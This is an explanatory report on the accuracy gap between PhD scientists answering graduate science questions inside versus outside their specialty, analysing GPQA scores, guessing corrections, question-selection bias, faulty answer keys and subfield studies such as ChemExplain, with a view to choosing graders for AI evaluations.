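# How accurately PhD scientists answer graduate science questions outside their own specialty, and what that means for choosing graders

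## What is compared, and how to read the scores

The expertise gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between scientists answering questions from their own area and comparably trained scientists from other areas answering the same questions. Most of the measurements are a by-product of testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where a team writes hard exam questions for the systems and then has people answer them for comparison. The best-known set, GPQA, holds 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of them right, and highly skilled people from outside it got 34%, even with web access.

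Evaluators test people on questions outside their training because somebody has to decide whether an AI system's answer to a research-level question is right. A grader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can only record which answers sounded convincing. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as getting a reliable signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system under supervision. Many proposed remedies break a hard judgement into small ones, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that they assume a single human can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece.

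Some oversight experiments depend on a gap between experts and non-experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) adopted a design called sandwiching, in which people without the relevant expertise try to get reliable work out of a capable but untrustworthy model. They may not consult experts, who only check the results at the end. The non-experts represent anyone who will have to supervise a system with more knowledge than they have. If they could answer the questions unaided, there would be nothing to study, so the experimenter first has to measure their accuracy without help.

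### The groups and the distances

An in-domain expert has or is pursuing a PhD in the question's area. Depending on the study, that area may be a whole field, such as chemistry, or a subfield, such as organic chemistry. An out-of-domain scientist has comparable training in a different field or subfield. A novice has no research training in the question's field or a nearby one.

Studies define "novice" differently. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with biology, and counted as novices people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and another 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. A graduate-level scientist among those 47 may be much closer to an out-of-domain scientist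 than to a philosophy graduate, so the study's novices would probably score quite differently from one another on a chemistry exam.

How far a question is from a person's specialty matters as much as which group the person is in. For example, an organic chemist who has spent ten years on palladium-catalysed coupling reactions might get three questions, each at a different distance from her work.

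The first, from another field, is a sample physics question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-to-run version of the test. It describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options is larger.

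The next question is from another subfield of chemistry: what is the magnetic moment of a dysprosium(III) compound at room temperature? The rule she learnt as an undergraduate uses only the number of unpaired electrons and gives about 5.9 Bohr magnetons. The correct value is about 10.6, because the orbital motion of dysprosium's electrons also contributes.

Her last question is on a different topic within organic chemistry. She has to say which stereoisomer forms when a sugar with an acetyl group next to the reacting carbon couples to an alcohol. A carbohydrate chemist knows immediately that the acetyl group blocks one face and the alcohol attacks from the other, but a palladium chemist has to work this out.

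These distances should predict accuracy on average, not question by question. Our chemist reads nuclear magnetic resonance spectra every week and knows that short-lived states give broad lines, so she may well do better on the physics question than on the dysprosium one. Labels are also coarse. Inspect Evals lets a user filter GPQA by field and by subdomain, such as genetics or quantum mechanics, which is enough for the first two distances. For topics inside a subfield, somebody has to compare the question with a particular person's work. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about why a chemical structure has the effect it has, let one chemist mark which questions fell outside his primary research area. That is sensible, though he may be more likely to mark a question as outside his area if he finds it hard.

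Differences in specialty within a subfield also cause problems for people who build these tests. For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten specialists from four branches of materials science to write claims and judge whether they were feasible. They expected a superconductor specialist to be unreliable on alloys, but specialists also wrote claims so close to their own work that a colleague from the same branch was often unlikely to be able to judge them confidently. The team eventually asked for claims that another expert in the branch could reasonably assess. This is an organiser's observation with no accuracy figure, but it concerns judging claims, which is closer to a grader's job than answering multiple-choice questions.

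### Correcting a score for guessing

Someone who knows nothing at all still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. To take this out, let p be the share of correct answers and m the number of options. Chance-corrected accuracy is

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Random guessing gives a score of 0, and answering every question correctly gives 1. The formula assumes that the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, so p = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the formula above.

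Suppose a scientist scores 40% on four-option questions. Then the share of answers she knew is k = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. On a 100-question test, she knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80, getting a quarter of those, or 20, right. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how AI models understand audiovisual art, applies the same correction to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. On a four-option question, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/3.

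The correction also widens gaps between groups. Two groups 30 points apart on four-option questions are 0.40 apart after correction; with ten options they would be 0.33 apart. The correction also matters a great deal when question formats differ. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machinery, includes both questions with one right option out of four and questions that ask the test-taker to mark each of several statements true or false. A score of 50% is no better than chance on the true-or-false questions but well above chance on the four-option ones.

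All-or-nothing scoring, by contrast, lowers scores. Zhang and colleagues gave test-takers sets of 4 to 10 true-or-false statements and asked them to identify all the correct ones. If only a fully correct set earns the mark, random guessing succeeds once in 16 tries with 4 statements and once in 1,024 with 10. Scoring format also matters when reading a figure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report relays a statement from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that 31% accuracy on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test beats the median expert biologist, even though each biologist answered questions matched to their own expertise. GPQA's experts scored 65%, but some of the difference is probably due to format, so the comparison is not a ranking of biologists.

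The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random, which is not quite true, so it can overstate or understate what they know. A trained scientist who does not know an answer can often rule some options out. If she can discard two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two, she scores 50% on average, and the formula gives an estimate that she knew a third of the answers when she knew none. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses the term "elimination credit" for marks that a language model gets by picking the least implausible option without recognising the answer, and people surely get such marks too. For an out-of-domain scientist, k is better read as a mixture of knowledge and elimination.

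Tempting wrong options can push a score below chance. A good question writer includes 5.9 among the options for the dysprosium question because half-remembered chemistry gives that answer. A chemist who trusts the undergraduate rule will get the question wrong every time, and so do worse than a philosopher who guesses blindly and is right one time in four. If 30 questions in 100 include a wrong option that she always picks, and she guesses at the other 70, she scores 17.5%, and k is −0.10. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which rescales agreement between a model's answers and its own evaluations in the same way, interprets negative values as systematic disagreement.

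How much a negative score like that means depends on the number of questions. On a 40-question test, a blind guesser averages 10 right with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so 7 right, which is also 17.5%, is not unusual. Formatting errors can also push a score below chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes some models' scores below the guessing rate to badly formatted answers, which its scoring counts as wrong. Skipped questions can lower a human average in the same way.

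### Answering a question and grading an answer

Most of the evidence on scientists outside their specialty comes from tests in which they answer a question by picking one of four options. A grader instead sees someone else's answer, often with a page of reasoning, and accepts or rejects it. Random guessing is right half the time in grading, compared with a quarter of the time in answering. A grader can err by accepting a bad answer or rejecting a good one, so grading studies report sensitivity and specificity separately.

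Answering a question and grading an answer are nearly the same task when the answer is just a letter, since anyone who can pick the right option can check whether the system picked it. When the system gives a worked solution, a scientist outside her specialty might grade better than she answers, because following a derivation is often easier than finding one. She might also grade worse, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can lead her to abandon a correct hunch.

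*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for studying this question. It draws on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Twenty validators, 17 of them with a PhD in a field relevant to their questions, checked step-by-step solutions and refined deliberately flawed ones. The flaws were meant to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. Even these validators sometimes reported lacking the expertise for a question, and the team then passed it to someone else.

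The medical part of the same project gives better evidence of how a grader's situation affects her answers. Practising clinicians answered 319 five-option exam questions while looking at a language model's long answer to each. The team had chosen the questions so that the model was wrong on 80% of them, and partway through they told the clinicians that it did poorly on this set. One clinician, who answered throughout, then agreed with the model less (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more (57.6%, up from 45.6%), though presumably with the same medical knowledge as before. This is only a hint, because the pool of doctors who supplied the second opinions showed no such shift, and the questions before and after the warning were different. But an ordinary answering test could not detect this kind of effect, because it doesn't show people another party's argument.

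Specialists also disagree with each other when they judge claims. In SFBench, each claim's author and then a second specialist rated it on a five-point scale from infeasible to feasible. Their agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 at first and rose to 0.74 after authors revised the claims that one had rated feasible and the other infeasible. The gap between specialists and non-specialists in answering questions is therefore indirect evidence about grading, and it is stronger evidence for short, checkable answers than for long arguments.

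### What to know before comparing two human scores

Human scores depend heavily on how the test was run, though a dotted line on a chart can make them look fixed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI systems, and much of what it requires of a human baseline applies to any human score. A reader should find out the following.

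- Who counted as an expert, and on which questions? In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which evaluates machine-written literature reviews, the "domain experts" are three people with research experience in language processing and related parts of AI. They also rated reviews on nine topics outside computer science. The biologists behind the pathogen test, by contrast, answered only questions that suited them. McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to disclose that kind of matching.

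- How long did people have? Zhang and colleagues gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes a question. GPQA's outsiders spent over 30 minutes on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, paid its experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

- Which tools did they have? The experts in the biology study could use anything except language models and colleagues. Web access brings its own hazard when a test is public: a few of that study's novices found questions posted in full online, and the team cut short its data collection on one question set.

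- What did they earn, and for what? McCaslin and colleagues warn that poor motivation can make a human baseline artificially low. Most participants in the written tasks of the biology study drew hourly pay with no bonus for accuracy. The study's authors point out that this left little reason to cheat. It also left little financial reason to struggle with a hard question.

- How did the questions get into the set? By the account in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that both expert validators got right and most non-expert validators got wrong. Those validators' own answers on the subset then show a huge gap by construction, and only fresh people can measure the real one. It also pays to check which set a quoted score belongs to. Inspect Evals gives 65% for GPQA's experts in its introduction and 69.7% beside its Diamond results, while OpenAI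 gives the GPQA expert baseline as 70%.

- Who set the answer key? Chen and colleagues took theirs from the published papers behind the questions. The key to the medical questions came from American exams, and most of the second-opinion doctors were British; on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, which could mean hard questions, a faulty key or different national practice. Recchia and colleagues set aside seven GPQA Diamond questions because their validators disagreed with the authors. If 5% of a key is wrong, an expert who is always right scores 95%.

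- Which number did the authors report, and from how many answers? TasteVal takes the best of at least two human attempts at each task. On a pass-or-fail task, two people who each succeed half the time would together score 75% by that rule. Sample size is easier to check and just as easy to forget: a score of 65% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

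## The gap between fields on GPQA

GPQA set out to collect questions that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web, and paid scientists from other fields to try them as a check. The best-known measurement of the gap between fields is a by-product of that check, which affects how reliable it is.

### From a draft question to a score

One of GPQA's creators wrote a blog post on an NYU site after critics on Twitter had pointed out a mistake in one question, and it covers much of the procedure. A tutorial on the aicatnews blog is second-hand, but it gives the order of the steps:

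1. A specialist writes a four-option question in her own field.
2. A first validator from the same field answers it and comments on its accuracy, objectivity and difficulty.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A second validator from the same field answers the revised version.
5. At the same time, three people from other fields try the question. They may use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they have to spend at least 15 minutes on it.

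The question the critics complained about had gone through this whole process. It concerns the depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise in a quantum computer, and the Kraus operators that describe its effect on a quantum state. The first validator got it wrong, blamed carelessness, and liked the question a lot. The second validator noticed that the question referred to the Kraus operators of a state, when only a channel can have them. The single round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed. The creator said one coefficient was also wrong. A physicist who got in touch after the release could still tell that the keyed option was right, because it met two mathematical conditions required of a valid answer.

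The project cost about $120,000, and experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the outsiders' low score, since they could win large bonuses for right answers and spent over 35 minutes on the average question. The creator's rough budget allows only 15 minutes for each expert validation. Actual times differed a bit, but if the budget is close, the specialists beat the outsiders in less than half the time, and the gap might be wider if both groups spent equal time.

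The people most accounts of GPQA call "non-experts" were trained researchers, whom this report calls out-of-domain scientists. They were PhD candidates in other domains according to From the New World, a newsletter, and PhDs in other fields according to the aicatnews tutorial. GPQA compares them with experts in the field and includes no novices, so its results can't show how well a history graduate, for example, would do.

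GPQA measures only the largest of the gaps that the palladium chemist faced, the one between fields. The creator describes experts answering each other's questions within a domain, so these validators were at least in the right field. It is less clear how often they were in the right subfield. The creator adds that even experts in the same subdomain can know quite different things, which presumably explains some of their mistakes. A reader of From the New World who has a PhD in organic chemistry suspected that most organic chemists would never find the answer to one organic chemistry question without writing out all the possible mixtures by hand, and maybe not even then. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that experts often get GPQA questions in their own field wrong.

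### 65% against 34%

The expert validators agreed with the answer key 65% of the time and the outsiders 34% of the time, a gap of 31 percentage points. The creator says in the NYU post that the 65% covers every question the team collected before filtering, not just the 448 questions called GPQA. An unsigned summary of the GPQA paper on Read the Docs lists 546 questions in that larger collection and 191 errors by the second validator. Since 191 is 35% of 546, the 65% is probably the second validator's score alone, on questions that the writer had already revised.

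After the correction for guessing, the experts score 0.53 and the outsiders 0.12. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the experts knew slightly more than half of the answers and the outsiders about one in eight. The outsiders' figure is less reliable because they beat blind guessing by only 9 points, and they could have gained all 9 by ruling out options that looked wrong. An outsider who could always discard exactly one option but knew nothing else would score 33%.

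The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With three attempts at each of 546 questions, the 34% would have a margin of error of about 2 points if all 1,638 attempts were independent. They aren't, because some questions are easier than others, but even counting each question only once would give a margin of about 4 points. The margin would be wider still if a few people supplied most of the attempts.

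A bigger worry is that the 31-point gap comes from questions designed to produce one. Their writers wanted questions that outsiders could not answer by looking things up, so GPQA leaves out most chemistry questions that a physicist could answer with a textbook and half an hour. On ordinary graduate exam questions, outsiders would surely do better than 34%, and the gap would probably be smaller. The questions that AI evaluators care about may be closer to GPQA than to an ordinary exam, but nobody wrote them to defeat a particular grader.

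It is also unclear what the outsiders lacked. The newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA tests "highly specific domain expertise" and that AI companies are wrong to call it a test of reasoning. The design partly supports this, since the builders wanted questions that generalists would fail. But reasoning seems to matter too. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with one attempt per question, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o scored 50.6%. The two models may also differ in what they know, and people are not language models. Still, a gain that large suggests that many of the questions require careful reasoning as well as specialist facts, and outsiders may be bad at that reasoning because they have never practised it.

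### The 74% figure

Many accounts give the experts a second score of 74%. To get it, the team read all the expert validators' responses. In a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the question's writer, the validator described his or her own mistake. A quarter of 35% is just under 9%, and adding this to 65% gives 74%. After correction for guessing, the 74% score becomes 0.65.

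The GPQA paper uses this figure to estimate how many questions have a single right answer. The adjustment makes sense for that purpose, because an expert who says "I dropped a minus sign, the writer is right" has given evidence that the answer key is correct, even though her own answer was wrong.

It is much less fair as a measure of how well experts do, because the validators recognised these mistakes in retrospect, and it is easier to see that an answer is right than to find it. The first validator of the depolarizing question accepted the writer's answer and blamed the disagreement on carelessness, without objecting to the faulty wording that the second validator noticed. More importantly, a slip is still an error. If a grader drops a minus sign and marks a right answer wrong, usually nobody shows her the answer key afterwards so that she can correct the mark.

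The outsiders also had no such allowance. They must have made careless mistakes too, though probably fewer as a share of all their errors, because many of their errors came from not knowing the subject. Suppose the team had forgiven a share s of the outsiders' wrong answers. Their score would have become

34 + 66s

If s is a quarter, as for the experts, the outsiders' score would rise to 50.5% and the gap would shrink to about 23 points. If s is 5%, their score would rise to 37% and the gap would be about 36 points. At about 13%, the two allowances cancel out and the gap stays at 31 points. Nobody knows which of these values is closest, so it's best to compare the two raw scores. Comparing 74% with 34% gives a 40-point gap, which overstates the experts' advantage.

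### What selection does to a gap

The human scores that people quote for GPQA Diamond are higher, at about 70% and 81%. Using people's answers to choose the questions helps explain why.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 equally hard questions and two experts who each get 65% of them right. If she keeps only the questions that both answer correctly, she keeps about 423 (0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225), and the two experts have a perfect score on those because she removed every question either of them missed. The remaining questions are no easier than the ones she removed, so new experts with the same ability would still get about 65% of them right.

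Selection distorts the outsiders' score in the opposite direction, making it too low. Suppose three outsiders try each of the 1,000 questions, each is right 34% of the time, and she keeps a question only if at most one of them gets it right. All three are wrong on about 287 questions, and exactly one is right on about 444, so she keeps about 732 (the two counts are rounded). The outsiders made 2,195 attempts on those questions and got 444 right, a score of 20%, but new outsiders would still score 34% on the same questions.

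If she applies both rules and uses her validators' own answers, she will report an 80-point gap when the real gap is 31 points. The outsiders' score of 20% (−0.06 after the correction) is also below the 25% expected from blind guessing. This below-chance score comes entirely from discarding questions that outsiders got right, and would occur even without tempting wrong options.

Real questions vary in difficulty, so selection also makes the test easier. Suppose experts have an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 500, for an average of 65%. Keeping only the questions that two experts both answer correctly would leave about 320 of the easier questions and 125 of the harder ones. New experts would score about 72% on those. The original experts' score would rise from 65% to 100%, but only 7 points of that increase would come from easier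 questions. The other 28 would appear only because the questions were selected using those experts' own answers.

### Where 81% and 70% come from

Diamond's actual rule is slightly looser than the one in the example. According to the NYU post, a question qualifies if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The summary on Read the Docs adds that a majority of the non-experts must have got it wrong, so at most one of the three can have been right. The example's rule would have kept about 169 of the 546 questions, which is fairly close to Diamond's 198.

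The 81% is the original validators' score on Diamond. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives it as 81.3% in the text and 81.2% in a chart, where it is labelled "expert human validators". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 81.2%. It is an odd human baseline, because the score would have been 100% by construction if the team had required both experts to be right. It is lower only because the team made an exception for experts who recognised their mistakes. An error rate of 19% means that at least 37 of the 198 questions got in through this exception, or about 74 if the score averages both validators. The 81% therefore depends mostly on how often the team used the exception, and is weak evidence of how a new specialist would do.

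The figure of about 70% comes from different people. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions so it could compare them with o1. It announced that o1 beat them, but the text of the announcement doesn't give their score. *Nature* reported, in an article excerpted by Human Progress, that they scored just under 70%. The more exact figure in circulation is 69.7%, which matches 138 right answers out of 198, so perhaps one expert answered each question.

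Several sources wrongly credit this number to the original GPQA paper of 2023. Inspect Evals describes its 69.7% as the baseline "from the paper", and *FrontierScience*, a later OpenAI paper, cites the GPQA paper for an expert baseline of 70%. This error makes the number look like the validators' score, which question selection would have inflated. OpenAI's experts had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is the better estimate of how a PhD scientist does on Diamond.

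OpenAI's 70% figure is still not a very good estimate of how accurately experts answer questions in their own field. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long the experts had, whether they could search the web, how much they were paid, or whether physicists answered only the physics questions. Most of the experts probably worked in their own field, since people working outside theirs scored much lower on GPQA, but this is a guess based on the score.

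The scores that people quote most often are therefore these:

| Score | Who answered | Which questions | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Scientists from other fields | The whole collection, before filtering | 0.12 |
| 65% | Expert validators | The whole collection, before filtering | 0.53 |
| 74% | The same validators, with recognised mistakes forgiven | The whole collection, before filtering | 0.65 |
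| 69.7% | PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | 0.60 |
| 81.2% | Expert validators | Diamond, which their own answers helped to select | 0.75 |

OpenAI's 70% is only 5 points above the 65% on the unfiltered questions. This is about the difference expected from the example with easier and harder questions, but the people were different, so the match could be a coincidence. The small difference also suggests that it is misleading to describe Diamond as "the hardest questions", as people often do. Diamond is hard for outsiders because the team removed questions that outsiders could answer, but it is probably a little easier for specialists than the full collection, because many of the faulty and most obscure questions are gone.

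Subtracting scores in different rows of the table gives gaps that nobody has measured. For example, 81% minus 34% is 47 points, but this compares experts on questions they helped to select with outsiders on the larger, unselected collection. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' page listing AI tests, wrongly gives 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts as scores on Diamond, when both come from the larger collection. Measuring the gap on Diamond would require testing new experts and new non-experts, and OpenAI's exercise covers only experts.

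Which model first beat human experts on Diamond depends on the baseline. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first. Stanford HAI says it was o3, which OpenAI launched that December with a score of 87.7%. The claims differ because o1's score of 77% or 78% is above OpenAI's baseline but below the validators'. The dispute still matters for judging how reliable human specialists are, but no longer for ranking frontier models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

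### Wrong answers in the key

All these scores measure agreement with the answer key, and some of the key is wrong, as GPQA's creator acknowledges in the NYU post. If experts disagree with the question writer on 35% of the questions, up to 35% could be faulty, or up to 26% after excluding the mistakes that the experts admitted. These are upper limits because experts also get good questions wrong without noticing.

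Diamond should have far fewer wrong answer keys, but two experts can still agree with a wrong one. The creator thinks this is rare but says that is only an intuition. How rare it is depends on why the key is wrong. Suppose that 20% of the collected questions have a wrong key, and that experts choose the keyed option on those only by chance, a quarter of the time. To average 65% overall, they must get 75% of the sound questions right. Requiring both experts to agree with the key then keeps 56% of the sound questions and 6% of the bad ones, so fewer than 3% of the surviving questions are bad. If the bad questions instead rest on a common misconception, and experts pick the keyed option 60% of the time, 17% of the surviving questions are bad. Expert agreement is therefore a good filter for typing errors and one person's confusion, but of little use against mistakes that a whole field makes.

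Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys without using experts. They used 114 AI models' answers to seven tests, including Diamond, to estimate each model's ability. Abler models choose the keyed answer more often on a normal question, but they tend to choose it less often when the key is wrong, because they are more likely to find the real answer. For each question, Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves, one in which a perfect model would always match the key and one in which it would never match, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

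Across the seven tests, another AI model labelled the answer keys wrong for 95% of the 200 questions that the method ranked most suspicious. The researchers thought Diamond's questions were too difficult to adjudicate without specialists, so they assumed its key was right when they tested the method. The 95% figure is therefore little help with Diamond. A flagged question may also be ambiguous, or too hard for even the best models. The method would miss errors that the models had memorised and misconceptions that they shared with the question's writer.

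*Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned Daily News digest, offers weaker evidence. It describes an independent audit of GPQA and two other tests, which reportedly found that up to 12% of questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers, and that the best models reached about 98% on cleaned versions. The digest does not name the auditor or give the share of broken questions in Diamond alone. It attributes top models' earlier plateau at 92% or 93% on Diamond to the broken questions.

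Models have since gone past that level. As of September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The top score amounts to 189 of 198 questions, so the model disagrees with the key on about 9. If 12% of Diamond's keys, or about 24, were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 88%. So either Diamond has far fewer wrong keys than that, or the models are reproducing some of the errors. They could have seen the answers in training. GPQA's creator also suggests that once a model is good enough, further gains may come from predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make. A few per cent of Diamond's keys are probably wrong, but only specialists working through the questions could confirm that.

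Errors in the full collection matter more for the expertise gap, because the 65% and 34% scores come from that collection. Wrong keys hurt experts more than outsiders, since someone who knows the true answer always loses the mark, while someone who guesses still gets it a quarter of the time. If 10% of the keys are wrong and both groups match those by chance, experts would score 69% on the sound questions and outsiders 35%, a gap of 34 points. In the most extreme case, the 26% of questions that experts missed without later admitting a mistake would all be faulty, and experts would never match the key on them. Experts would then be right on 65 of every 74 sound questions, or 88%, and outsiders on about 37%, a gap of 51 points. That is very unlikely, because it assumes that experts always notice their own mistakes. Still, errors in the key have probably made the gap between fields look smaller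 than it is, whereas the way the questions were written made it larger.

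## The gap between subfields of one field

GPQA's expert validators were in the right field, but a chemistry question can still fall outside a chemist's specialty. Four studies bear on how much accuracy experts lose in that situation, and their results differ widely. In one, a chemist scored 52 percentage points lower outside his own area. In another, the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a question scored only about 3 points above the average for everyone who answered. The other two did not compare people inside and outside a subfield, but they give reasons to doubt that specialists are reliable even near their own specialty. Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks the teams set.

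### One chemist inside and outside his area

The 52-point gap comes from ChemExplain, a set of 1,180 four-option questions that Chen and colleagues built from 383 published papers in organic synthesis, catalysis, materials chemistry and medicinal chemistry. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or a reaction and names an effect that chemists observed. Each option attributes that effect to a different feature that is present in the drawing, so the test-taker has to decide which feature is mainly responsible. A language model worded the questions, but it had to take the correct explanation from the source paper.

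Five faculty members and three PhD or postdoctoral researchers answered the same 600 questions before seeing any text from the papers. They averaged 73.3%, or 0.64 after correcting for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. Everyone got the same mix of topics, so these scores measure how well chemists answer questions from across chemistry. GPQA matched its experts to its questions roughly as closely.

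One of the eight, called Expert A by Chen and colleagues, has worked in organic and medicinal chemistry for more than 15 years. He is the chemist who labelled the questions as inside or outside his own area. He scored 94.1% on the 340 inside it and 42.3% on the 260 outside it, or 0.92 and 0.23 after the correction for guessing. His overall score of 71.7% is close to the group's average and does not show this difference.

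The paper includes one question of each kind with his reasoning. The question outside his area is about a molecule whose excited state flips its spin unusually fast. He chose the carbonyl group as the cause, following a general rule of organic photochemistry that carbonyls promote such flips. The right answer is the sulfur-containing core. Sulfur is heavier than the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen around it, and heavier atoms couple an electron's spin more strongly to its motion. People who work with these molecules know that the version with oxygen in place of sulfur flips much more slowly, even though it has the same carbonyl. His mistake resembles trusting the undergraduate rule on the dysprosium question.

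The question inside his area was about what stabilises the favoured arrangement of molecules in a reaction with a phosphoric acid catalyst. GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that did best on the full set, chose the phosphate group, which holds the molecules together. The chemist pointed out that the phosphate does this in every competing arrangement, so it can't explain why one is favoured. He correctly chose a weak hydrogen bond that forms only in the favoured arrangement. GPT-5.4 had identified the same bond but dismissed it as secondary. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped him see which comparison to make, which an outsider might not have learned from a textbook.

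### Whether the outside questions were just harder

If Expert A tended to mark the questions he found hard as outside his area, he would score lower on that set even if his specialty made no difference.

GPT-5.4's scores are some evidence against this. It answered 84.6% of his outside questions correctly and 70.6% of his inside ones, so the outside questions were easier for it. This comparison is only useful if questions that are hard for chemists also tend to be hard for the model, which was true to some extent on this test. GPT-5.4 missed 10% of the questions that all eight chemists got right and 42% of those that at most four got right.

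The paper's counts also allow a closer comparison, between questions on which the model did equally well:

| Expert A's label | GPT-5.4 was right | GPT-5.4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside his area | He got 230 of 240 (96%) | He got 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Outside his area | He got 100 of 220 (45%) | He got 10 of 40 (25%) |

His gap is 50 points on the questions the model got right and 65 points on those it got wrong. General difficulty, at least as measured by the model's errors, therefore doesn't account for the gap.

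The outside questions may still have been harder for him for reasons other than specialty. He may read drawings of metal complexes slowly, or he may have been tired when he reached a run of polymer questions. A better check would be to look at how the other seven chemists did on his two sets. If they did at least as well on his outside questions as on his inside ones, the gap would almost certainly come from him rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

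The timing of the labels is a bigger worry. Each chemist answered a question, read the evidence from the source paper, and then rated the question's quality. Chen and colleagues do not say at which stage Expert A marked the question as inside or outside his specialty. If he did it after reading the evidence, he often knew that he had just made a mistake, and he may have marked some questions as outside his specialty to explain his mistakes.

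Suppose hindsight led him to relabel x of his wrong answers from inside to outside. Without the relabelling, he would have scored 320/(340 + x) inside and 110/(260 − x) outside. These scores are equal when x is about 107, so to produce the whole gap he would have had to relabel 107 of the 150 outside questions that he missed. That is hard to believe of a careful person. If he relabelled 47, the gap without relabelling would be 31 points, the same as GPQA's, which is less far-fetched. So hindsight could have widened the gap a good deal, but it probably does not explain all of it.

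### How far one chemist's result can be trusted

The split comes from one person, Expert A, who supplied the labels himself. Chen and colleagues chose him for a detailed comparison with GPT-5.4 and do not report the same split for the other seven experts. Their paper is a preprint.

The counts in the table above are also odd, because all eight are multiples of ten, which would almost never happen by chance. Somebody may have rounded them. They may also have scaled up a smaller sample, since 32 right out of 34 and 11 out of 26 give exactly the same percentages. With 600 separate answers, the margin of error on the 52-point gap would be between 6 and 7 points either way. With 60, it would be about 21 points, so there would still be a gap, but it could be anywhere from 31 to 72 points.

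There is some indirect evidence that the other chemists had similar gaps. Chen and colleagues report how many of the eight chose the keyed answer to each question:

| Chemists who chose the keyed answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50 |
| 7 | 100 |
| 6 | 210 |
| 5 | 204 |
| 4 or fewer | 36 |

If each chemist had the same 73.3% chance on every question, the number of right answers per question would have a variance of 8 × 0.733 × 0.267, or about 1.57. If some questions were harder for everybody, the variance would be larger, because the chemists would tend to get the same questions right or wrong. The actual variance is only about 1.1, which means the counts cluster around five and six much more than either case predicts.

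Different specialties would produce this pattern. If each question fell inside five chemists' specialties and outside the other three's, and all eight had Expert A's accuracies of 94.1% inside and 42.3% outside, they would average 5.97 right answers per question with a variance of 1.01. The actual average is 5.86, which is surprisingly close for such a crude model. Discarding questions that few chemists got right would also narrow the spread, but the paper describes the 600 questions as a sample of those an AI judge had accepted and mentions no such step. The eight chemists' overall scores are too similar for differences in general ability to explain the pattern. So Expert A may well be typical, although this argument depends on the same paper's counts being sound.

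The wrong answers also suggest that chemists outside their areas were often guessing. On 414 questions, two or three of the eight chemists were wrong, and on 321 of those they chose different wrong options. Random choice among the three wrong options would also give about 321, if a two-to-one split counts as different. Individual chemists had reasons for their choices, as Expert A did for choosing the carbonyl, but there is no sign that one wrong option attracted most of them. Scattered errors are easy to outvote, and the keyed answer was the most popular one on 99.7% of the questions.

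### Predicting results in neuroscience

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found a much smaller advantage for people whose specialty was close to the question. Their test, BrainBench, uses abstracts of papers that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The test-taker sees two versions of an abstract with the same background and methods, and has to pick the one with the real results. The other version has altered results, for example with the roles of two brain regions swapped or an increase turned into a decrease. Guessing would be right half the time.

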